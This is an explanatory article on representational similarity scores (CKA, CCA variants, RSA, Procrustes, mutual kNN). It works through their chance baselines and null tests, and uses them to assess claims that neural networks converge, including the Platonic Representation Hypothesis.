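# Baselines and null models for claims that neural networks converge on similar representations

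## How two networks are compared and what convergence means

Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a list of numbers. Researchers call the table of a layer's lists for a set of inputs its representation, and they compare the representations of two networks with a similarity score. When such scores are high, or rise from weaker models to stronger ones, researchers often describe the networks as converging. Whether that description is right depends on how the scores compare with a baseline, the score the same comparison would give if the networks lacked the relation in question. A null model is a way to produce that baseline, such as computing the score on random numbers or on an untrained network.

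The baselines of the common scores lie far apart. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well two representations agree on the similarities among all pairs of inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the CKA of unrelated random matrices. For two matrices of equal width d and n inputs it comes to d / (d + n + 1), so 1,024 inputs and 4,096 independent features on each side yield about 0.80 by chance alone. Mutual kNN, the average share of each input's k nearest neighbours that two representations have in common, behaves quite differently. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, report a mutual kNN of 0.135 between an image model and a language model on 1,024 image-text pairs with k = 10. Chance gives 0.0098,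 so the low-looking score is about 14 times its baseline. (The ratio is somewhat generous, since 0.135 is the best of many layer pairs and 0.0098 holds for a single pair.)

### Paired tables and what counts as the same

Every comparison starts with two matrices, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per feature. Row i of X and row i of Y must belong to the same input or, when one network processes images and the other text, to an image and its caption. The columns don't have to correspond, since their order is arbitrary and their number can differ (X may have 768 and Y 4,096). Before most comparisons, researchers centre the columns by subtracting each column's mean.

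Because the columns have no fixed meaning, a score has to ignore some differences between X and Y. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) orders the usual choices from narrow to broad. Reordering the neurons changes nothing of substance. Rotations and reflections preserve every distance and angle between inputs, and uniform rescaling preserves the angles. An invertible linear map can stretch one direction and squash another, which changes both distances and angles.

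Researchers disagree about whether a similarity score should stay the same when a representation is transformed by an invertible linear map. One argument that it should is that a following linear layer can undo any such map, so the network's output need not change. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) object that training is sensitive to these maps, and that separately trained networks agree on the directions in which their representations vary most, which they consider information worth keeping. They also prove that a score unaffected by these maps cannot distinguish between any two full-rank representations that have at least as many neurons as there are examples in the sample.

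To illustrate the choice, suppose two networks each represent the same four pictures with two features, one tracking the kind of thing shown (animal or vehicle) and the other its size. The network that produces X separates the pictures mainly by kind, while the one that produces Y separates them mainly by size.

| Input | X, kind | X, size | Y, kind | Y, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
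| horse | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| bicycle | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| lorry | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Two representations can hold identical information but differ in which pictures they place close together. Depending on the similarity measure, scores for such a pair can range from perfect agreement to none.

### The scores

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the linear combination of X's columns and the linear combination of Y's columns that correlate most, then the next such pair uncorrelated with the one before, until the narrower matrix has no directions left. The usual summary is the mean of these correlations:

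mean CCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ) / p, where p is the smaller width.

Applying an invertible linear map to either matrix does not change mean CCA. In the toy case, each column of Y is a multiple of a column of X, so both correlations are 1 and mean CCA is 1.

Two variants of CCA try to give unimportant directions less influence. *SVCCA* (2017) introduced singular vector CCA, which keeps only the principal components that explain a chosen share of each network's variance, then averages the correlations between the two sets. The result can depend on the threshold. Kind carries 80% of the variance in X and size carries 80% in Y, so a threshold of 80% keeps only kind from X and only size from Y. These are uncorrelated, so SVCCA is 0. A threshold of 99% keeps everything, and SVCCA is 1. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, 2018) introduced projection-weighted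 CCA (PWCCA), which keeps all directions but takes a weighted mean, with larger weights for directions that account for more of X. If two correlations are 0.9 and 0.1 and their weights are 4 and 1, PWCCA is 0.74, while the plain mean is 0.50. Published formulas for the weights differ, so PWCCA values from different papers are not always comparable.

Linear CKA compares sizes as well as directions. With ‖A‖ for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and X and Y centred,

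CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

Building a table of inner products between all pairs of inputs for each network, then measuring how closely the two tables agree, gives the same number. Rotation and uniform rescaling leave CKA unchanged, but a general linear map can change it. For the four pictures, the numerator is 128 and the denominator is 272, so CKA is 0.47. Kornblith and colleagues explain how CKA differs from CCA by writing both scores in terms of principal directions. Both add up the squared overlaps between the directions of X and those of Y, but CKA multiplies each squared overlap by the variance along the two directions. Agreement on a direction with high variance in X but low variance in Y therefore adds little to the score. Linear CKA is the same as an older statistic, the RV coefficient. A kernel version, RBF CKA, replaces the inner product with a function that falls off with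 distance, and a small bandwidth makes close pairs dominate.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, begins with the table of distances between all pairs of inputs in each network and correlates the two tables, usually by rank:

RSA = rank correlation of the distances in X with the distances in Y.

Only the order of the distances matters, so uniform rescaling has no effect. Rotation also has no effect with Euclidean distances, but it can have one with correlation distances, which depend on the choice of axes. In X the closest pairs are the two animals (cat and horse) and the two vehicles (bicycle and lorry), whereas in Y they are the two small things (cat and bicycle) and the two large ones (horse and lorry). In both networks, the pairs furthest apart are cat and lorry, and horse and bicycle. The RSA score with Euclidean distances is 0.50.

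Procrustes distance is the difference that remains between X and Y after rotating and reflecting Y to bring it as close to X as possible.

d = the minimum of ‖X − YQ‖ over all rotations and reflections Q.

Both matrices need the same width, and the distance depends on their scale unless they are normalised first. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, convert the distance d into a similarity, 1 − d / ‖Y‖, which is 1 for a perfect fit and can fall below 0. In the toy case, no rotation improves the fit, so the distance is √8 and the similarity is 0.37.

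All of these are global scores, since every pair of inputs enters into them. Mutual kNN is local. For each input i, take its k nearest neighbours in X and its k nearest neighbours in Y, count how many inputs appear in both sets, divide by k, and average over the inputs:

mutual kNN = mean over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score is unchanged by rotation, uniform rescaling or any other distortion that preserves the neighbour sets, even if distant inputs move a long way. Other linear maps can change it. With k = 1, the cat's nearest neighbour is the horse in X and the bicycle in Y, and the other three inputs also have different nearest neighbours in the two spaces, so the score is 0. The literature on convergence also uses two related measures. Cycle-kNN is the share of inputs for which at least one neighbour in one space has the original input among its own neighbours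 in the other space. CKNNA is a version of CKA restricted to pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both spaces.

### Null hypotheses, p-values and effect sizes

A null hypothesis states what would be true if there were nothing to find. The simplest one for two representations is that the pairing of their rows carries no information, so the cat's row in X is no more related to the cat's row in Y than to the lorry's. Four rows in X can be paired with four rows in Y in 24 ways. The scores for all 24 pairings form the null distribution, and their average is the chance baseline. The p-value is the share of these pairings, including the true one, that score at least as high as the true one.

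| Score | True pairing | Average over all 24 pairings | Pairings scoring at least as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.00 | 0.67 | 8 |
| Linear CKA | 0.47 | 0.49 | 12 |
| RSA | 0.50 | 0.00 | 12 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.37 | 0.21 | 12 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 1 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 24 |

The CKA of 0.47 is slightly below its chance average, while the RSA, though nearly the same size, is well above its average. The CCA score is perfect, but so is the score for a third of the pairings (p = 0.33), so four inputs cannot establish that these networks are related. With a thousand inputs, there are too many pairings to list, so researchers draw a few hundred at random.

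A small p-value means that a score this high would be rare under the null hypothesis. It is not the probability that the networks are unrelated, and it does not measure how similar they are. In a large sample the null distribution is narrow, so even a trivial excess over chance can have a tiny p-value. Measuring the degree of similarity requires an effect size, and several can be calculated from the same data. Koepke and colleagues' score of 0.135 means that the two models share an average of 1.35 of every ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance (a score of about 0.01). That result can be correctly described in three ways that give very different impressions: 14 times chance, 0.125 above chance, or 13% of the way from chance to complete overlap.

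Testing many pairs of models can also produce false positives. Gröger and colleagues compare 204 pairs, each with one vision model and one language model. Even if no pair were related, about ten would pass a threshold of p ≤ 0.05 by chance. The standard remedy, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values and tightens the threshold so that the expected share of false positives among the pairs declared related stays below a chosen level.

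### Four claims under one word

Researchers use "convergence" for claims of very different strength. The weakest is that two networks are related at all, meaning that their similarity scores are higher than they would be if the rows were paired at random. Rejecting the null hypothesis of random pairing is enough to support this claim. The claim requires little similarity, since two image networks will satisfy it if they both respond to brightness.

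A stronger claim is that two networks are more alike than a control model would be, where the control shares some of their properties but lacks the one that is supposed to cause the similarity. Morcos reports that networks that generalise are more similar to one another than networks that only memorise their training data. Similarly, Kornblith and colleagues report that networks trained on two different image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, had similar early layers but were much less similar to untrained networks. An untrained network still receives the same images through the same architecture, so a random shuffle of the rows cannot replace it as a control.

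Another claim is that similarity rises with capability. This claim is about the trend across many models, not how high the scores are, so a rise from 0.05 to 0.15 counts as a trend just as a rise from 0.85 to 0.95 does. Measuring the trend requires a baseline that stays constant as models grow, but the chance level of CKA rises with width.

The strongest claim is that networks approach the same representation. It implies that similarity keeps rising until only the permitted differences, such as a rotation, remain. Similarity that levels off at 0.2 would contradict it. Koepke and colleagues argue that full convergence would require agreement on fine distinctions as well as broad categories. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a theorem for one family of training methods. It states that separately trained solutions coincide up to a rotation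 if two modalities render the same world and the pairs of examples that training pulls together relate the same world states in both. The extent to which real images and captions meet that condition is an empirical question. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes what two models share by the full set of alignment criteria they pass, rather than by a single verdict.

The claims are distinct, because networks can be related without growing more alike, and they can grow more alike even if they will never become the same.

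### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known convergence claim comes from a position paper, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). It argues that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and in different modalities "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name alludes to Plato's cave, with images and captions as shadows of the same world. Models that learn from either should recover the world behind them.

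Researchers dispute how much the hypothesis asserts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes a modest reading, on which models come to share a statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations, from a strong one, on which they recover the structure of reality itself. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the "statistical model of reality", as Huh and colleagues explain it, is not a representation, so representations could not converge to it. Both points concern what the networks are supposed to converge to, not the measurements of convergence.

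The central experiment compares vision models with language models. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from a Wikipedia dataset and fed the images to vision models of several families and the captions to BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA language models. From each layer of a vision model they took the vector of the class token, a slot that summarises the image, and from each layer of a language model they took the average vector over all words of the caption. They cut off extreme values, scaled each vector to length 1, and computed mutual kNN with k = 10 for every pairing of a vision layer with a language layer. The reported score for two models is the maximum over those pairings, of which there would be 768 for a vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32.

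They then plotted the scores against language performance, measured as 1 minus the bits the model uses to encode each byte of ordinary web text. Agreement with the vision models rose roughly linearly with language performance. As expected, scores were higher for CLIP, a vision model trained on images together with captions.

In a second experiment, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, again with k = 10, and grouped the models by how many of 19 other visual tasks they could solve. The models that solved more tasks had more similar representations. The two experiments address the claim that similarity rises with capability. They provide only indirect evidence that models approach the same representation, so Huh and colleagues also rely on theory to support that claim.

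Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks and more data narrows the choice. Second, larger models search a larger space of functions, so they are more likely to find the best representation, if a single best one exists. Third, deep networks are biased towards simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this bias to strengthen with size. Each reason implies a smaller set of acceptable solutions, but none establishes how similar the remaining solutions must be, or by which similarity score.

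A more formal argument does specify an endpoint for convergence, but in an idealised world. This world is a sequence of discrete events, and each modality observes every event through a one-to-one mapping, so no information is lost. A contrastive learner is a model trained to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. At its optimum, the inner product of the vectors for two observations equals their pointwise mutual information plus a constant. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two things occur together and how often they would if they were independent. A one-to-one mapping leaves those frequencies unchanged, so a learner that sees only images and one that sees only text arrive at the same inner products, apart from the constant. As an illustration, Huh and colleagues derived one layout of colours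 from the pixels that occur near each other in photographs and another from language models' representations of colour words, and found the two roughly alike.

The argument predicts a linear CKA of exactly 1 as well as shared neighbours, because the two learners would have the same table of inner products once centring removes the constant. But Huh and colleagues say the proof holds only for one-to-one observations, and real captions omit most of what a picture shows. They suggest that alignment may instead rise to a cap set by the information the two inputs share. They also found that longer, more detailed captions raised the agreement between language and vision models, which supports this suggestion.

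"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports cross-modal scores of at most 0.16 on a scale that ends at 1, and leaves open whether the remainder is noise or a major difference between the models. To interpret these scores, it would help to have a ceiling, such as the score of two good vision models given the same images, which ought to agree.

Huh and colleagues also report that CKA, which they tried first, showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They defend mutual kNN by arguing that CKA is too strict, because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. When they restricted a CKA-like score to fewer and fewer neighbours, the trend became clearer. The defence is reasonable for a claim about neighbourhoods, but their idealised argument implies agreement on the whole table of similarities, including the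 one between an orange and Bill Gates. Gröger and colleagues find that the rise in CKA largely disappears after correcting for chance, while the rise in mutual kNN remains. Huh and colleagues also chose mutual kNN after seeing the weak trend in CKA, which weakens the evidence a little, although they report the results for the alternatives too.

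## The scores that unrelated representations receive

Two representations X and Y count as unrelated if the rows of X are independent of the rows of Y. The chance level of mutual kNN depends only on the number of neighbours and the number of inputs, both of which researchers choose, while the chance level of CKA also depends on the networks themselves. Correcting for chance therefore affects the two measures differently.

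### How accidental correlations add up

Suppose that X has dx features and Y has dy, all independent of one another, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The true covariance between any feature of X and any feature of Y is then zero, but the covariance measured on a sample of n inputs almost never is. Gröger and colleagues show that the squared sample covariance of one such pair averages 1/(n − 1). With 1,024 inputs, a typical covariance is about 0.03 in magnitude, too small to count as a finding.

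But the numerator of CKA adds up the squares for every pair of features, and there are dx · dy pairs. Squares can't cancel, since a covariance of −0.03 contributes as much as one of +0.03. If C is the table of sample covariances between the two sets of features, the expected total is

E‖C‖² = dx · dy / (n − 1).

Two representations with 768 features each have 589,824 pairs, and the total comes to about 577.

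The denominator of CKA shows whether 577 is a lot. It contains the same kind of sum for each representation compared with itself. For 768 independent Gaussian features, that sum has two parts. The features' own variances contribute 768, and accidental covariances within the representation contribute about another 577, for a total of 1,345. Chance CKA is therefore about 577 / 1,345, or 0.43. The same calculation for any two widths gives

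chance CKA ≈ 1 / √((1 + n/dx)(1 + n/dy)),

which simplifies to d / (d + n) when both widths are d. As the width grows, the accidental part dominates both the numerator and the denominator, so the score approaches 1. Gröger and colleagues describe the baseline as growing in proportion to d/n, which is accurate while the width is small compared with the number of inputs. With 4,096 features and 1,024 inputs, d/n is 4, whereas the formula gives 0.80.

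Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, give the same formula for large random matrices. Murphy and colleagues use an approximation with n + 1 in place of n. This small difference arises because centring the columns removes one degree of freedom.

Murphy and colleagues also tested the effect directly by comparing a fixed 1,024 × 1,024 matrix of Gaussian random numbers with other random matrices that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. CKA rose steeply with the number of columns, although every pair was unrelated. The formula gives 0.07 at 10 columns, 0.50 at 1,024 and 0.71 at 250,000. It levels off at 0.71 because only one matrix grows. For a chance score to be close to 1, both representations must have many more columns than there are inputs.

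The next table applies the formula to two representations with the same number of equally important directions. These are calculated values, not measurements.

| Directions of equal variance | 1,024 inputs | 10,000 inputs | 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| 768 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.008 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

A researcher would need about 14,600 inputs (19 times 768) to bring the baseline below 0.05 with 768 directions. The comparisons of vision and language models that follow Huh and colleagues' protocol use 1,024 inputs.

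Larger language models tend to be wider, and under this formula wider models get higher chance scores, so similarity can appear to grow with model size even when the representations are unrelated. Suppose a vision model with 768 directions of equal variance is compared on 1,024 inputs with unrelated language models of increasing width. Chance CKA is 0.46 for a language model with 1,024 such directions and 0.62 for one with 8,192, the width of the widest models in Gröger and colleagues' comparisons. Real networks don't spread their variance evenly over all their features, so this example shows the direction of the effect but overstates its size.

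Chance scores stay very close to their average. Bavaud (2022), in *Exact first moments of the RV coefficient by invariant orthogonal integration*, derives the mean and variance of linear CKA (there called the RV coefficient) when every orientation of one representation relative to the other is equally likely. For Gaussian representations with 1,024 features and 1,024 inputs, the formulas give a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of about 0.0007. Unrelated representations would therefore get almost the same score on a second sample of inputs of the same size, so replication and narrow error bars are not evidence that two networks with a high CKA are related.

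### Why effective dimension matters more than width

In most trained networks, some directions carry far more variance than others. What matters for chance CKA is then the effective dimension,

D = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²),

where the λs are the variances along the principal directions. Chun and colleagues describe this quantity as a soft count. If 30 directions have equal variance and the others have none, D is 30, however many features the layer has. If all d directions have equal variance, D equals the width. For Gaussian features, D simply takes the place of width in the formula:

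chance CKA ≈ 1 / √((1 + n/Dx)(1 + n/Dy)).

Directions with little variance produce only small accidental covariances, so they add little to a score that a few high-variance directions dominate. For example, a layer with 4,096 features has an effective dimension of about 4 if one direction carries half of the variance and the other 4,095 share the rest equally. On 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers of this kind would have a chance CKA of 0.004, while two unrelated layers of the same width with evenly spread variance would have one of 0.80. A wide network can therefore have a lower baseline than a narrow one.

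Preprocessing changes the baseline too. If a few columns have very large variances, dividing each column by its standard deviation keeps them from dominating and raises the effective dimension. Clipping extreme values, as Huh and colleagues do, can have a similar effect. Two papers that report CKA for the same pair of networks may therefore have different chance levels if they preprocess the activations differently.

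Researchers don't need to know D or assume Gaussian features to find the baseline for their own data. Josse and Holmes (2013), in *Tests of independence and Beyond*, give an exact formula for the average over all shuffles of the rows, which statisticians had worked out by 1995:

average CKA over all shuffles = √(βx · βy) / (n − 1).

Here β is the effective dimension calculated from the n sampled rows. Shuffling the rows of Y doesn't change the denominator of CKA, so only the numerator needs averaging. The average of Y's table of inner products over all shuffles has one value everywhere on the diagonal and another everywhere else. These two values depend on Y's total variance but not on which inputs are similar. The average numerator is therefore the product of the two total variances, each summed over inputs, divided by n − 1. Dividing this by the denominator gives the formula.

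The four pictures from the toy example provide a check. In each network the variances along the two directions are in the ratio 16 to 4, so β is 20² / (16² + 4²), or 1.47. Dividing by n − 1 = 3 gives 0.49, which matches the average CKA over the 24 pairings.

The sample value β is smaller than D, because n inputs can spread over at most n − 1 directions after centring. For Gaussian rows, β is about (n − 1)D / (n + D), and substituting this into the exact formula gives the approximate Gaussian formula. With D = 768 and 1,024 inputs, β is about 438, and 438 / 1,023 is again 0.43. The Gaussian formula takes D rather than β, so a researcher who used the sample's effective dimension of 438 in it would get 0.30, which is too low.

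The exact formula also covers kernel versions of CKA, with β calculated from the kernel table. In RBF CKA with a very small bandwidth, each input counts as similar to almost nothing but itself, so the kernel table is close to an identity matrix and β is close to its maximum of n − 1. The baseline is therefore close to 1 for any two networks. Gröger and colleagues found raw scores near 1.0 when they compared vision and language models with a bandwidth of 0.1.

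Effective dimension may also explain a result from Murphy and colleagues, who compared image networks with brain recordings from people who viewed the same pictures. Shuffled recordings gave nearly the same CKA as correctly ordered ones, but random numbers of the same shape gave different scores, even when they matched the mean and standard deviation of each point in the recording. Murphy and colleagues suggest that CKA responds to a general pattern in brain activity, but the exact formula allows a simpler explanation. Neighbouring points in a brain recording are correlated, so a recording has a lower effective dimension, and hence a lower baseline, than independent random numbers of the same shape. Matching the means and standard deviations doesn't introduce those correlations.

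Width still matters in real networks, because wider layers often have more effective dimensions. Gröger and colleagues tested this with two families of vision models, DINOv2 and AugReg, whose members differ mainly in width. Using the same 1,024 images throughout, they measured the CKA score that shuffled pairs rarely exceeded. This threshold rose with the combined width of the two models being compared (correlation 0.88). In separate simulations, they replaced Gaussian noise with heavy-tailed noise, which trained activations often resemble more closely, and found only slightly less inflation.

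### Canonical correlations

CCA ignores how much variance each direction carries, so a low effective dimension gives no protection. Its baseline follows from the exact shuffle formula. CCA in effect rescales all directions of a representation to equal variance before comparing them, a step called whitening. For a whitened representation of width d (with d below n), β is exactly d. The average squared canonical correlation for two unrelated representations of equal width is therefore

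average squared correlation = d / (n − 1).

For 768 features and 1,024 inputs, this comes to 768 / 1,023, or 0.75. The mean of the unsquared correlations is at least as high, since a number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square. In the toy example the formula gives 2/3, which matches the average mean CCA of 0.67 over all pairings because every correlation there is 0 or 1 and squaring doesn't change it.

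The score is so high because the spaces spanned by the two sets of features have to overlap. After centring, each feature is a list of 1,024 numbers that add up to zero, so it lies in a space of 1,023 dimensions. The features of X and the features of Y each span 768 of those dimensions. Two such subspaces must share at least 768 + 768 − 1,023 = 513 dimensions, just as two planes through the same point in a room must share a line. Any direction in the overlap is a combination of X's features and also of Y's, so its canonical correlation is exactly 1. At least 513 of the 768 correlations are therefore perfect, whatever the networks have learned. The remaining 255 have an average squared value of about 0.25.

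Once the width d reaches n − 1, each set of features normally spans the whole space, and all 1,023 available correlations are 1. Kornblith and colleagues' proof covers this case. Gröger and colleagues found that mean CCA peaks when d is close to n and then declines roughly as n/d. Dividing the sum of the correlations by the width would produce this pattern. With 4,096 features, for example, 1,023 perfect correlations and 3,073 zeros average to about 0.25. The lower score would then result from the division and not from any better separation of related from unrelated networks.

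SVCCA can avoid most of the inflation because it discards directions before it applies CCA. If it keeps 20 principal components from each network, the average squared correlation by chance is 20 / 1,023, or about 0.02, regardless of the original width. Gröger and colleagues found that SVCCA's baseline hardly changed with width when the number of components was fixed. The baseline can still be high if SVCCA instead keeps enough components to explain 99% of the variance. For evenly spread noise with 768 features, that rule would retain several hundred components.

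PWCCA keeps all the directions and changes only their weights, which can't lower the score if the correlations are already perfect. Gröger and colleagues found that its chance level approaches 1 once the width is about as large as n. It stays there as the width grows further, because directions that don't exist in the sample have no weight. Mean CCA can fall from 1 to 0.25 for the same unrelated networks.

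### Shared neighbours

Mutual kNN has a simpler baseline. Take one input, the cat picture, in a set of n pictures. There are n − 1 other pictures, and k of them are its nearest neighbours in X. If Y is unrelated to X, the cat's k nearest neighbours in Y are a random draw of k pictures from the same n − 1. Each of the k neighbours in X therefore has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being a neighbour in Y. The number of shared neighbours follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, and its average is k · k/(n − 1). Dividing by k, as the score does, gives

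chance mutual kNN = k / (n − 1).

With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the baseline is 10 / 1,023, or 0.0098. Two unrelated representations share no neighbours for about nine inputs in ten. In the toy example, with one neighbour and four pictures, the baseline is 1/3, which matches the average over the 24 pairings.

The formula doesn't include width or effective dimension because the argument uses only the identity of the neighbours, not their distances or the number of features used to compute them. The formula also holds when a few inputs are neighbours of very many others, which often happens in high-dimensional data. A shuffle is equally likely to send any ordered pair of inputs to any other, so the average over all shuffles is still exactly k/(n − 1).

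With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the hypergeometric variance of the number of shared neighbours gives a single input's score a standard deviation of about 0.03, three times the baseline. If the inputs were independent, the average over all of them would have a standard deviation of about 0.001. Gröger and colleagues point out that this independence is an additional assumption. Neighbourhoods overlap, so the true standard deviation of the average can be larger.

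The baseline depends on k and n, which makes scores from different experiments hard to compare. Raising k from 10 to 100 with the same 1,024 inputs raises the baseline to 0.098, while using 100,000 inputs and keeping k at 10 lowers it to 0.0001. Related scores can also have quite different baselines with the same settings. With k at 10 and 1,024 inputs, each input has 10 chances to succeed under cycle-kNN, each with a probability of about 0.01, so unrelated representations score about 0.09. A score of 0.12 would therefore be only slightly above chance for cycle-kNN but about 12 times the baseline for mutual kNN.

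Counting shared neighbours resembles a method that Josse and Holmes trace to studies of disease outbreaks in the 1960s. Researchers linked cases that occurred close together in time, separately linked cases close together in space, and counted the links that appeared in both sets. A high count suggested an epidemic.

### Distance tables and rotations

RSA averages zero when the rows are shuffled because it is a correlation. It subtracts the mean of each distance table before comparing them, and shuffling leaves no association, on average, between the remaining values. Gröger and colleagues confirmed in simulations that RSA's chance level stays near zero as the width grows. Two unrelated networks should therefore have an RSA of about 0, even at widths where their CKA would be 0.80.

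The difficulty with RSA is its p-values. A set of 1,024 inputs has 523,776 pairwise distances, and when standard software calculates a p-value for the correlation between two lists of these distances, it treats the distances within each list as independent. They aren't, because each input appears in 1,023 of them. If one picture is unlike all the others, all 1,023 of its distances are large.

As an extreme case, suppose each of 1,024 inputs has a number for how unusual it is in each representation, and the distance between two inputs is the sum of their two numbers. The ordinary (unranked) correlation between the two distance tables then equals the correlation between the two lists of 1,024 numbers, which has a standard deviation by chance of about 0.03. Treating the 523,776 distances as independent gives 0.0014, about 23 times too small. A correlation of 0.03 would then appear to be more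 than 20 standard deviations from zero when it is only about one. Real distance tables lie somewhere between this case and full independence.

The remedy is to shuffle the inputs and recompute the distance table, so that all of an input's distances move together. Josse and Holmes warn that shuffling the individual entries of the table is a different procedure. Four pictures can be shuffled in 24 ways, but the six distances between them can be shuffled in 720, and most of the resulting tables could not come from rearranging the pictures. Mantel had introduced the correct test for correlations between distance tables by 1967, long before the name RSA existed.

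Procrustes similarity rises with width. Gröger and colleagues show this in simulations and attribute it to the same accumulation of accidental covariances that affects CKA, but they don't give an exact formula. The two extremes are easy to calculate for representations of equal overall size. If no rotation improves the fit, the remaining distance is √2 times the size of Y, and the similarity is 1 − √2, or −0.41. Unrelated representations come close to this when they are very narrow compared with the number of inputs, n. When the width is far greater than n, evenly spread random features place all the inputs at almost equal distances from one another in both spaces. A rotation can then fit one arrangement onto the other almost perfectly, and the similarity approaches 1. A score of zero may therefore be well above chance for narrow networks and well below it for wide ones.

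### Inflation when the networks are related

So far this section has considered representations whose true similarity is zero, but most networks that researchers compare are related to some degree. Gröger and colleagues prove that the chance component of the score remains when the true similarity is above zero.

In their example, each feature of X mixes a signal with noise, and the matching feature of Y mixes the same signal with separate noise. The signal makes up a fraction ρ of the variance in both, so matching features have a correlation of ρ, and the true CKA (with unlimited inputs) is ρ². If the signal accounts for half of the variance, the true CKA is 0.25. But if the number of inputs stays fixed and the width increases without limit, the measured CKA approaches 1 for any value of ρ. This happens because different inputs are almost at right angles to one another in very wide representations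 of this kind. Each network's table of inner products is therefore close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the two tables agree.

The earlier calculation extends to finite widths. Adding the shared signal to the expected numerator gives, for a true CKA of c,

expected CKA ≈ c + (1 − c) · d / (n + d).

The second term is the chance baseline multiplied by the difference between 1 and the true score. The table shows the values calculated from the formula for 1,024 inputs, under the assumptions of this example.

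| True CKA | d = 768 | d = 1,024 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

If two networks with a true CKA of 0.25 both grew from 1,024 to 4,096 features with no change in what they share, their score would rise from 0.63 to 0.85, and they would appear much more alike. The scores can also rank pairs in the wrong order. An unrelated pair with 4,096 features scores 0.80, while a pair with 768 features and a true CKA of 0.50 scores only 0.71.

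Inflation also makes real differences in similarity look smaller. At 4,096 features, raising the true CKA from 0 to 0.50 raises the measured score by just 0.10. Josse and Holmes describe a simulation with the same effect, in which Smilde and colleagues gradually increased the correlation between two initially uncorrelated matrices. The raw score rose only from 0.85 to 0.99.

Subtracting the baseline would not recover the true value. For the pair with 1,024 features, 0.63 minus 0.50 is 0.13, about half of the true 0.25. Dividing the difference by 1 minus the baseline does recover it here, but this example is unusually simple, with equal variances and a signal equally strong in every direction. If the networks instead shared a few dominant directions, their effective dimensions would be low and the inflation would be small. Corrected estimators of CKA remove the chance component without assuming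 such a simple structure.

Sampling can also bias CKA downwards. Chun and colleagues consider brain recordings, which capture only a small share of the neurons in a region. Recording too few neurons can make identical populations look different, especially if their activity has a high effective dimension. This matters less for artificial networks, where researchers can record every feature of a layer, unless they keep only a random subset to save memory. Because too few inputs make unrelated representations look alike, a comparison with few inputs and few recorded features can be wrong in either direction.

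## Estimators that subtract the chance component

CKA compares two tables of inner products between all pairs of inputs, K for one network and L for the other. These tables show where CKA's chance component comes from and how to remove it.

### Each input's similarity with itself

The numerator of CKA multiplies each entry of K by the matching entry of L and adds up the products. Off-diagonal entries can be positive or negative, and for unrelated networks their products roughly cancel. Each diagonal entry is the squared length of one input's vector, which is never negative, so the diagonal products can't cancel.

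In the toy example of four pictures, every diagonal entry is 5 in both tables. The four diagonal products contribute 100 to the numerator of 128, and the other twelve contribute 28. Most of the CKA of 0.47 therefore comes from comparing each picture with itself.

The same thing happens in a larger sample of 1,024 inputs with 768 independent features of equal variance. Diagonal entries are about 768, while the others are typically about 28 in magnitude. The diagonal holds only 0.1% of the entries but supplies the whole expected numerator and 43% of the denominator, so the baseline is 0.43. Chun and colleagues show that the diagonal's contribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n and would vanish with unlimited inputs.

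Deleting the diagonal after centring removes most of the bias, but not all. Each row of a centred table sums to zero, so if the diagonal entry is 5, the other three entries sum to −5. The remaining entries in both tables therefore have a negative average, and the product of two negative averages is positive, which biases the estimate upward.

### The unbiased estimator, term by term

The numerator of CKA, divided by roughly n², estimates a quantity called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is zero for independent representations. Let k and l be the two networks' inner products before centring, and let a, b, c and d be separate random inputs. Then

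HSIC = E[k(a,b) · l(a,b)] − 2E[k(a,b) · l(a,c)] + E[k(a,b)] · E[l(c,d)].

The term with two inputs is large when pairs that are similar in one network are also similar in the other. The remaining terms centre the similarities. The term with three inputs removes agreement that arises because some inputs have high inner products with all the others in both networks. Its factor of 2 subtracts the overall averages one time too many, and the term with four inputs adds them back.

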